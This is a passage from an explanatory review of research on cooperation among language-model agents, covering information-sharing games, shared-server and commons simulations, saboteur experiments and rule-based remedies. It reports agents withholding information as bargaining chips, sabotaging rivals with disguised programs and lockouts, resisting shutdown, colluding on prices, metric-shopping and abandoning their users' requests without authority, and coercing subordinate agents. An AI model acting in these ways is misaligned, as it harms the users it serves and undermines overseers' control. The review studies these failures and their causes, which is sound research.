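No agent earns more by defecting, so this is not a social dilemma. If one agent asks for the last piece it needs and another sends it, the group earns $10,000 more and the sender's own revenue stays the same. An agent that gives its partner's revenue any positive weight (a *k* above zero, as defined earlier for training rewards) has a reason to send the piece. At a *k* of zero it has no reason either way, and only an agent that wants to finish ahead of the others has a reason to refuse.

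Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction-utility gap. The instruction covers everyone's revenue, but the simulation credits each agent only with the tasks it submits, so an agent that ignores the instruction loses nothing directly. Many small favours at work are like this, such as adding a missing detail to a colleague's notes.

The experiment is therefore designed to have no structural pressure, at least at the start. Pressure could arise during a run if the other agents began to share information only in exchange for something, because an agent that gives its own pieces away would then have less to bargain with.

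Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of the ceiling, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The more capable o3 managed only 17 per cent, so a capable model can cooperate badly. Yadav and colleagues took their measure of general capability from a public ranking based on people's votes, and its correlation with output across all eight models was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the results don't rule out an effect of capability.

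Partial cooperation also achieves less than one might expect, because a task needs all its pieces. The o3 agents answered about 60 per cent of requests. If an agent is missing four pieces and each has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the next round, all four arrive only 13 per cent of the time, and otherwise the agent has to wait.

### Separating ability from willingness

A low total could mean that agents refused to share, or that they forgot to ask for what they needed. To distinguish the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece on each agent's behalf, leaving the agents only to answer requests and submit tasks, so a group that still did badly was presumably withholding. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit, so poor results showed a lack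 of competence.

The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
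| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 reached 95 per cent of the ceiling when software answered its requests, so it knew what to ask for and when to submit. It reached 15 per cent when software made the requests and o3 answered them, no better than when o3 did both, so its problem was responding to the other agents.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It reached 86 per cent when it only had to respond to requests, but 26 per cent when it had to make them, even though every request was sure to succeed. The totals alone might suggest that both models were uncooperative, but Flash helped when asked and was bad at organising its own work.

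The method works less well for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as unwilling. With automatic requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50 per cent of the ceiling to 17, and GPT-5-mini's from 39 to 19, even though the automation saves the agents work. GPT-5-mini finished half as many tasks despite answering a larger share of requests than before, 65 per cent instead of 45, so withholding alone can't explain its decline. Both models also became worse at submitting tasks that were ready, so the automatic requests may have confused or distracted them.

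OpenAI's models have the four lowest scores for willingness. Affonso's games also showed large differences between developers, and the free-riders in the public goods game were OpenAI models too. How a company trains its models may matter more here than how capable they are, although a single prompt may also suit some companies' models better than others.

### What the agents wrote

In every round, each agent had to add a note of "private thoughts" to its moves. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, bargaining with it or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39 per cent of o3's notes and 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent planned to answer two other agents' requests first to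 build goodwill.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the weak cooperators made deliberate strategic choices, but grant that a model's notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. The prompt tells agents to list their actions before writing their thoughts, so a note may be an explanation made up to fit moves the agent had already written down. It could still influence later rounds, because agents can reread their old notes.

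The notes also don't predict which models withhold. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained the suspicious phrases, although the automated test put it among the unwilling models. The two analyses also used different runs, and o3-mini averaged 27 tasks in those that supplied the notes, compared with 103 in the main results.

o3's notes do match its behaviour: it wrote about information as something to trade, and it often failed to send what others asked for. But a search for phrases can't show why it thought trading made sense. One of its notes reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This worry was groundless, because an agent keeps any piece it sends. But the printed prompt doesn't include this rule, and it describes sending as a "transfer". An attentive agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its own list. An agent that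 missed this would have thought that helping others meant giving up its own information.

The same note suggests another explanation for o3's very low output. If ten identical agents all wait to receive something before they send anything, none of them ever sends anything. Tit for tat avoids this by cooperating in the first round. A single cautious o3 agent in a group of generous partners might receive what it needed in the first round and share freely afterwards. Putting one o3 agent among nine copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro would show how much of the failure came from o3's disposition and how much from being grouped with copies of itself.

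### Three attempts to improve cooperation

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes, one at a time. They added a protocol to the prompt that told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit tasks as soon as possible. They paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared. And they hid the other agents' results. The table shows the average number of tasks finished, out of about 204.

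| Model | No change | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

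The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, a larger increase than any other change produced, as one would expect if o3 had been unwilling to help for nothing. The bonus is 10 per cent of a task's value, which Yadav and colleagues describe as tiny, but it applies to each piece, so the agents that supply all four pieces for a task together earn up to 40 per cent of its value. It also affected more than sharing. The share of requests that o3 answered rose from 60 to 69 per cent, while its score for submitting ready tasks rose from 45 to 77 per cent, even though the bonus paid nothing for submitting.

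GPT-5-mini doesn't fit the diagnosis either. The protocol doubled its output, while the bonus raised it by about three quarters. If the model had understood the job and merely been unwilling, clearer instructions should have helped less than the bonus did. GPT-5-mini may not have taken "cooperate" to mean sending everything on request, which the protocol spelled out without changing anyone's payoff.

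Hiding results had the most uneven effect. It helped the weaker models, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to less competitive thinking once agents could no longer compare earnings. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 132 tasks to 112, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate. It also fell to 126 with the bonus. Both drops are small enough to be chance. Hiding results removed not only the board showing everyone's revenue but also public system messages and each agent's memory of its own notes. A model that improved may have done so because it competed less, or just because its prompt was shorter.

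(Contracts and reputation systems, which come later, go further and change how agents deal with each other.)

### Which cause the experiment identifies

Under the same rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum output, while o3 reached only 17 per cent. Replacing one competent agent with another removed most of the failure, so the cause wasn't structural, apart from any pressure the agents created by bargaining with each other. Isolated slips can't explain o3's low output either, because it persisted through 20 rounds and across repeated runs.

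That leaves design, and the flaws differ by model. Flash needed better working habits, and GPT-5-mini apparently needed a clearer instruction. For o3, the fault could be a trained tendency to bargain or a misunderstanding of the word "transfer". A tendency to bargain would require retraining, while adding one sentence stating that senders keep a copy might be enough to fix a misunderstanding. Yadav and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these two explanations, but a rerun with that sentence added could, and it would be inexpensive.

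The numbers are rough because each result averages only five runs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 76 per cent of the ceiling in ten-round games, 46 per cent in the standard 20 rounds and 68 per cent in 30 rounds, and there is no obvious reason why the middle length should be hardest. Results for the best and worst performers are steadier. At 30 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 83 per cent and o3 about 25 per cent. With 20 agents instead of ten, they reached 73 and 18 per cent. But all these runs used the same basic prompt, and Ye and colleagues' experiments showed how much a change of format alone can affect a model's cooperation.

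### Tests on newer models

The eight models date from 2025. Later studies have put related questions to newer ones, though not in the same simulation.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) measured what agents do when helping earns them exactly as much as not helping. An agent can either answer its own question, worth 0.35 points, or spend points to uncover a danger in another agent's task and warn that agent. If it helps, the team earns 1 point and the agent receives a share of that. When helping costs 0.10 points and the share is 0.45, the agent nets 0.35 either way, but the team gains more if it helps. Malenfant varied the share and the cost, and scripted the partners to always do their part. The table shows how often three models helped.

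| Model | Helping loses 0.05 points | Helping is neutral | Helping gains 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | over 99% |

All three models understood the payoffs almost perfectly in a separate check, so the differences in the middle column reflect disposition rather than ability. Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, almost never helped unless it gained by it. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of the cases where helping lost it points. Nemotron wasn't disobeying a group instruction, because these agents had a private payoff to pursue, whereas Yadav and colleagues had told theirs to work for the group. But its results show how much a developer would be relying on that instruction. They also suggest that a small bonus can have a large effect on an otherwise indifferent model.

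A model's disposition can also vary with the setting. In Malenfant's full game, other language models replaced the scripted partners. Fable 5 then sought the information its partner needed in 56 per cent of cases when there was no fee, and in 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15.

A model may also fail to help because it never notices that anyone needs help. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, and scored each one only on tasks it could solve alone. In one task, a supplier announced a price rise while a colleague with a planned order was on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the colleague's order and placed it early, saving the team £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same announcement but protected only its own orders. In another task, Opus 5.5 checked a colleague's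 surgery list and caught a mistake involving a patient's latex allergy, while Astra never opened the list.

In a closer study of six models, Wu and colleagues found that the model hadn't noticed the need in 88 of 91 such failures. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. This pattern is much more like Gemini 2.5 Flash's problem than o3's. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also did well at getting facts from their teammates, passing 88 per cent of those tests compared with 30 per cent for open-weight models. These results don't show whether the leading models would withhold a fact when asked for it, because in these tests the teammate held the information.

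Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found a much clearer link with capability. They split the information for simple problems between two agents and compared the pair's score with that of one agent that had all the information. The weakest of their 11 models lost about half of their solo success when working in pairs, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. Failing pairs made up facts, didn't ask each other questions, or accepted an answer without checking it. Each pair worked towards a single joint answer, so the agents had no individual earnings to compare. Greater capability may well fix this kind of failure without changing a habit like o3's bargaining. That would help to explain why Yadav and colleagues, whose totals combine the two, found such a weak correlation.

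Developers can also train agents directly to share information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that three models shared more of their private information, and shared it earlier, after training that rewarded them for doing so. But the rate at which evaluators found agents withholding information stayed between 18 and 19 per cent.

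## Simulated workplaces and shared resources

The agents in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company could do little except ask for a fact, send one or submit a task. Other researchers have had agents work on real computers for hours, with real programming tools and no list of permitted actions, or draw on a shared resource that shrinks when they take too much. Such simulations can reveal forms of defection that nobody thought to offer as an option. However, they are expensive to repeat, and an agent makes so many decisions in four hours that it is hard to tell which feature of the set-up led to the result.

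### Three agents on one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each worked on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on the server, written in the programming language Python. The researchers asked each agent to move this backend to a different language, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. None of the agents knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

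All the models quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access, and disguised their own code as routine software or as a rival's. The attacks became more aggressive as the episodes went on. One Mythos Preview agent saw that locking the others out was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable.

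An episode could end in four ways: one agent locked the others out, which Anthropic counted as a settlement by force; all but one gave up, which it called passivity; all three agreed on how to stop (a truce); or the four hours ran out with nothing settled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised in notes they left with the code, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had disguised.

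The 98 per cent figure is based only on how the episodes ended. In some, one agent had won by force before it reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says the Mythos models often locked the others out before settling, and concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force sooner.

The three agents' sabotage counts as defection even though they had made no agreement. Colleagues who share a server normally leave each other's accounts alone, and the agents broke this norm and left the users worse off as a group.

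### What caused the sabotage

The test from the first section starts by correcting the agents' error, which here was mistaking conflicting instructions for hostility. The agents that reached a truce had usually recognised that their rivals were only following different orders. Telling every agent this at the start would probably prevent much of the sabotage, but the three users would still want different languages.

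The outcome also depended on the model. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to a recurring inability of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to consider the goals of others. Under the same conditions, the newer Mythos 5 nearly always found a way to end the conflict, though every model began with sabotage.

The last step requires a competent agent from another developer, but Anthropic tested only its own models. These share much of their training, so the fact that they all fought is weak evidence that any agent would. Models from different developers do treat other agents differently. *coercion and deception in ai to ai management* describes a test in which a manager agent deals with a subordinate that refuses a task. Anthropic's models never made threats, while models from every other developer tested did. Those other models were highly coercive when the prompt described the agents as manager and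 subordinate rather than peers, though they were also more likely to suspect a test in that case.

The incompatible instructions are harder to classify. Each was reasonable by itself, and giving one agent the same target as another would still have left the third in conflict with both. Each agent had to take the other users' goals as given, so this part of the cause was structural. But a single organisation had set all three tasks and could easily have removed the conflict. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that a coordinator with real authority could have chosen one language before work began. Three separate companies sharing a server would have no such coordinator.

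The agents also had no built-in way to talk to each other. Some left notes in the code instead, so a truce was still possible, but the lack of a channel gave the misunderstanding time to grow. Anthropic reports no runs that change these conditions one at a time. Most likely, the instructions created the conflict, the misreading and the missing channel turned it into sabotage, and the choice of model largely determined how it ended.

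The commentary argues that contradictory tasks and full administrative rights rarely occur together in ordinary use, and warns against treating 98 per cent as a forecast for real systems. Anthropic had already partly answered this by saying that behaviour in real deployments inspired the experiment. An unplanned case suggests that agents may fight even without contradictory tasks. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 agents that were working on maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started them in the same directory, where they shared files and competed for use of the system under a shared limit, although nobody had set them against each other. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

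### A truce at the users' expense

Evenly matched agents have a good reason to settle. If three of them fight, each has a one-in-three chance of finishing its task, less whatever damage the fight does. Drawing lots would give each the same chance without the damage.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents reached a settlement of this kind by holding a tournament. They compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner took over the codebase. The contest was not quite fair, because the Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust. It expected its language to win, called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up on what their users had asked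 for.

The commentary concludes that the truce worked but the agents failed the users they represented. Some disappointment was unavoidable, since three users could not all have their own language in the same backend. But the tournament also took the choice away from them. A speed test can show which version runs fastest, but a user may have wanted Go because the rest of the company's software uses it. The losing agents kept their agreement with the other agents by giving up what their own users had asked for, and they had no authority to do that. In the truces where the agents stopped and called for a human, the users could still decide.

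Both kinds of ending count as truces in Anthropic's figures. Choosing a model by its truce rate therefore means judging it by how well agents get along with each other, which can be bad for the people they work for. In a pricing experiment from the same work, for example, between three and eight agents sold the same product at the same cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

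### Copies that fail together

When agents share a model, instructions and information, they tend to make the same choices, even when they could choose almost anything. In an early version of a project to build a computer game, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

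Identical moves in a prisoner's dilemma do more harm than identical branch names. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version with messages, and they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. When players always make the same move, one can never defect alone, so with the payoffs used earlier, every defection lowers the pair's combined score by 4 points instead of 1.

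The largest failure of this kind involved a queue, in which agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded the system with automatic programs that each sent 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

The queue was also a social dilemma. An agent could improve its own chances by asking more often than the others, but every request used bandwidth that all of them needed. Agents from different developers would have had the same incentive, so part of the cause was structural. But because these agents were alike, none of them held back, whereas a more varied group might have included some that asked once a minute or stopped when they noticed the congestion.

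Failures like these are correlated, meaning that many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. Suppose 30 schedulers use a cluster that can handle five of them overbooking on the same day, and each overbooks on 5 per cent of days. If they overbook independently, six or more do so on about 0.3 per cent of days, or roughly once a year. If they are copies that always act alike, all 30 overbook on 5 per cent of days, or about 18 times a year. They average 1.5 overbookings a day in both cases, so a developer who tested the schedulers one at a time would not see the difference.

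Any of the three causes can lead to correlated failure. Thirty copies can misread the same date, share the same flawed reward or respond to the same incentive. Correlation also makes the causes harder to tell apart. If one copy defects and its owner replaces it with another copy, the defection continues, just as it would if the incentives were to blame. Only a competent agent built differently can show which it was. And when every agent defects in the same minute, an outsider may suspect a conspiracy among agents that have never exchanged a message. (Agents that do see each other's conduct can follow it deliberately: Anderson mentions one that cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue a real cyberattack, an incident described later.)

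Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but still to behave much more alike than people would. Newer models that clash less do not necessarily work together better. In the full version of the game project, groups of up to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. The older models opened hundreds of conflicting proposed changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

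### A shared lake

Overuse of a natural resource can take months to show, and by then the stock may be beyond recovery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates this problem in GovSim, where five copies of a model fish the same lake for 12 months. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tons every month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent.

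An agent that takes one ton more than this gains that ton immediately, but the lake holds two tons fewer the next month. If all five agents share the cut needed to refill it, each loses 0.4 of a ton. The greedy agent gains 0.6 of a ton overall, while the group loses one ton. Leaving a ton in the lake is therefore like contributing to a public goods game in which the organiser doubles the pool and divides it among five players. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, each ends with 20 tons, compared with 120 if they all show restraint for a year.

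Many of the models available in 2024 emptied the shared fishing lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues also used the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a polluted river, giving each model 15 runs across the three scenarios. Eight of the 13 models in their main comparison never kept a resource going for the whole year. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to a lack of foresight. Agents lasted significantly longer when the prompt told them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The researchers call this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?" But the prompt also contained the sustainable amount, so the calculation may have helped the agents more than the moral principle did. Conversation also reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

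In a later test, a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing together for three months. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could be chance, but the average catch per agent also fell by nearly half. In one of the better runs, the newcomer began with a large catch and reduced it after the others talked to it.

Later work also finds a difference between strong and weak models, but complicates the explanation. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the universalization prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, DeepSeek-V3 could lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to fish more sustainably. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models on a commons that in some versions had a leader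 with special powers. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini scored almost perfectly on several tests of reasoning about the resource, such as working out how fast it grows back, but the resource did not last as long when they managed it as it did with GPT-4o or o3. An agent can evidently reason correctly about a resource and still fail to act on that reasoning, or fail to persuade the others.

Newer models still fail in some versions of the game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents govern a similar commons by their own rules. In one condition, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted an average of 10.8 rounds and groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8.

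Under the same rules, some models sustained the lake's fish stock and others depleted it, so most of these collapses point to the design of the agents, including a lack of skill. They provide little evidence about structural defection, because in GovSim, as in the Vending-Bench Arena, nobody replaces a moderate agent with a greedier one after poor results.

### Six ways to overfish

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim to test how much damage one bad member can do. They put four agents in each group and told one to be uncooperative in one of six ways. A language model drafted several month-by-month plans for the chosen behaviour, discarded those that broke the rules, scored the rest, and revised the best one as the game went on. The table gives the six behaviours and how long the fish lasted in groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents.

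| Behaviour | What the agent does | How long the fish lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share | Shortest |
| First-mover advantage | Takes early, so that the others must accept what is left | Shortest |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens harm if refused | In between |
| Panic buying | Takes early for fear that others will | In between |
| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to overfish | Longer |
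| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers, even at its own cost | Longest |

According to the paper's summary, cooperative groups survive all 12 rounds, while any uncooperative behaviour can trigger a collapse within one to seven rounds. But in the results by model, averaged over the six behaviours, cooperative groups survive all 12 rounds only with the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Rounds survived, all four cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative |
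|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Mistral-7B agents emptied the lake even without a saboteur. The comparison with GPT-4o's 53 per cent makes the perfect scores look more impressive than they are, because four agents taking 10 tons each leave a margin that five agents would not.

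One of the greedy plans was to take 25 tons a month. If the other three agents kept taking 10 tons each, the lake would run out in the fourth month, and the greedy agent would have caught at most 100 tons, less than the 120 it could have caught by cooperating for the year. The other three could have saved the fishery by cutting their catches to about 8.3 tons each, but the greedy agent would then have caught three times as much as each of them every month, giving another agent a reason to copy it.

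Punishment is an odd item on the list because game theory relies on it to sustain cooperation. In the plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the agent takes between 6 and 8 tons and warns the others not to exceed 8. When another agent takes 15, the first agent takes 40 every month from then on. This strategy is called grim trigger, and one agent that misread a number could set it off and end the fishery for everyone. An honest agent could also start panic buying after misreading a neighbour's catch, although in this experiment the prompt caused all six behaviours.

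It is less certain how well the plans hid their purpose. A language model scored each plan partly on how hard it would be for a defence to detect. It gave one greedy plan full marks for this, although the plan's first message included the words "Maximum extraction mode." Human annotators recognised the behaviour in 29 of 30 runs, but they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

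Elaborate planning made the sabotage much more damaging. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, catches, equality and overuse into a score, which was 100 for a cooperative group of GPT-4.1-mini agents. The score fell to about 51 when the saboteur used a single plan without scoring or revising it, and to 16 when it used the full method. The collapses therefore show what a well-prepared saboteur can do, and a careless or mildly selfish agent might do less harm.

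### A saboteur on the team

Whether a team survives a bad member also depends on the other members, who must first work out whom to trust. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest scout. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

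Agents that discount claims made by only one member of their group can resist a liar, but they may ignore a member who knows the right answer. Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option and facts that only individual members knew favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and the other models' groups only 17 to 36 per cent, though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

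*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a longer test in which the agents had real work to protect. Six agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini shared a computer and a scientific task: to simulate three families of random networks, analyse them and write a report for publication. A coordinator randomly assigned the other roles, with three agents running the simulations, one analysing the results and one serving as auditor. In six of the eleven runs, one agent also received a private briefing that presented five distortions of the data and the report as scientific standards it had to enforce. The experimenter had first asked the model directly to commit fraud, and it refused.

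The same briefing had different effects in different roles. As the analyst, the saboteur divided the results by a quantity that did not belong in the calculation. The auditor objected that nobody had documented this step, so the saboteur documented it, and the auditor approved the results. When the saboteur ran a simulation, other agents caught it by comparing its numbers with what they expected. In one such run, the coordinator demanded a correction six times, and the team finally left the data out and submitted an incomplete study. In another, the coordinator wrote a program to undo the saboteur's changes and the saboteur wrote one to undo the coordinator's, although nobody had suggested that either do so. As the auditor, the saboteur altered its colleagues' simulation code at least six times, and its corrupted data remained at the end.

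The prompt, which is part of the agent's design, caused the sabotage, since correcting the briefing would have ended it. The saboteur believed it was defending proper method, so it may not have seen itself as defecting, and this may have made it more persuasive. Its teammates accepted distortions more readily when it openly defended them as principle than when they appeared without explanation. The auditors mostly checked whether a step was on record and seldom whether it made sense, perhaps because of their instructions. The study used one small model and only six sabotaged runs spread over several roles, so the findings for any single role rest on very few cases.

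Teams can also fail to prevent harm when every member is well behaved. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that teams of cooperative agents could be less safe than the same model working alone. Much of the gap came from a diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own assignment and none took responsibility for overall safety. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, often for good reason, so this too looks like a design flaw that appears only when agents work together. Greater capability did not reliably remove the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of all the models on one task and the smallest on another.

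*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured how teams respond to a misbehaving member over 720 three-minute episodes of a cooking game. Four agents running on GPT-5.4-mini prepared soups while chatting, and in three quarters of the episodes one of them had a hidden instruction to misbehave about 30 per cent of the time. A "reneger" promised to do one job and did another. A "misallocator" did useful work that belonged to its teammates. A "disruptor" left half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places, so the damage appeared later and elsewhere.

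Teams named the agent responsible in 88 to 97 per cent of episodes, most often when it was the disruptor, but naming it did little good by itself. Teams recovered better when a single message both identified the agent and described what had gone wrong. This happened in 61 per cent of episodes with a reneger and 31 per cent with a disruptor. Teams tended to repeat the same order to a disruptor, but its behaviour was fixed, so no order could work. It helped when another agent did the job instead. Heo and colleagues see the combined message as the key to recovery, but it might equally be a sign that the problem was easy to understand and therefore easy to work around.

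They also tried telling the agents to identify and directly confront whoever was causing a breakdown. The table shows the average number of soups under the ordinary and the stronger instruction.

| Team | Ordinary monitoring | Stronger monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Stronger monitoring helped most against the disruptor, but it reduced honest teams' output by more than a third. Heo and colleagues attribute this loss to agents mistaking ordinary delays for misconduct and making accusations, each of which interrupted the work of both the accuser and the accused. That can't be the whole explanation, because teams with a reneger should have suffered from the same interruptions but hardly did.

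The stronger instruction to be suspicious gains a team 2.1 soups when a disruptor is present but loses it 3.0 when every member is honest, so it raises the average number of soups only if more than about 59 per cent of teams contain a disruptor.

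## Tests of ways to keep agents cooperating

If a remedy works, that is also evidence about why the agents defected, as in the test from the first section. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because a payment can make up for a flaw in an agent, as the sharing bonus did for o3 in the simulated company.

### Changing the rules of the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the agents' instructions fixed and changed the rules the agents acted under. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own points. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning.

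The agents played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. Both could earn 5, but each gains by undercutting the other until they reach 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner who will quadruple it. The partner decides whether to share the proceeds without seeing the investor's choice.

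With no support for cooperation, nearly all the models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the exception, cooperating about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms.

Under repetition, agents kept the same partners, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but saw each new partner's record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

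A mediator is a trusted third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates for both schedulers if both delegate, and defects for a scheduler that delegates alone. Then a scheduler never does worse by delegating than by overbooking. If the other scheduler delegates, delegating earns 3 points and staying out earns at most 1. If the other stays out, delegating earns the same as overbooking, because the mediator defects for it.

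A contract makes agents pay each other depending on their moves. Suppose a scheduler that overbooks owes the other 3 points. If its partner holds back, overbooking then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 from holding back. If its partner overbooks, holding back earns 3 points, while overbooking earns only 1 because the two payments cancel. With the usual payoffs, any payment above 2 points makes holding back the better choice in both cases.

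The agents had to write these mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a draft, the group voted, and the winning draft applied to everyone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can make full cooperation an equilibrium, provided that future rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that depend on them. Universal defection is also still an equilibrium, so only an experiment could show which equilibrium the models would reach.

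The table gives the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the groups achieved. Zero is what they would earn if everyone defected, and 100 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. (These are shares of earnings, not of cooperative moves.)

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
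| No support | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
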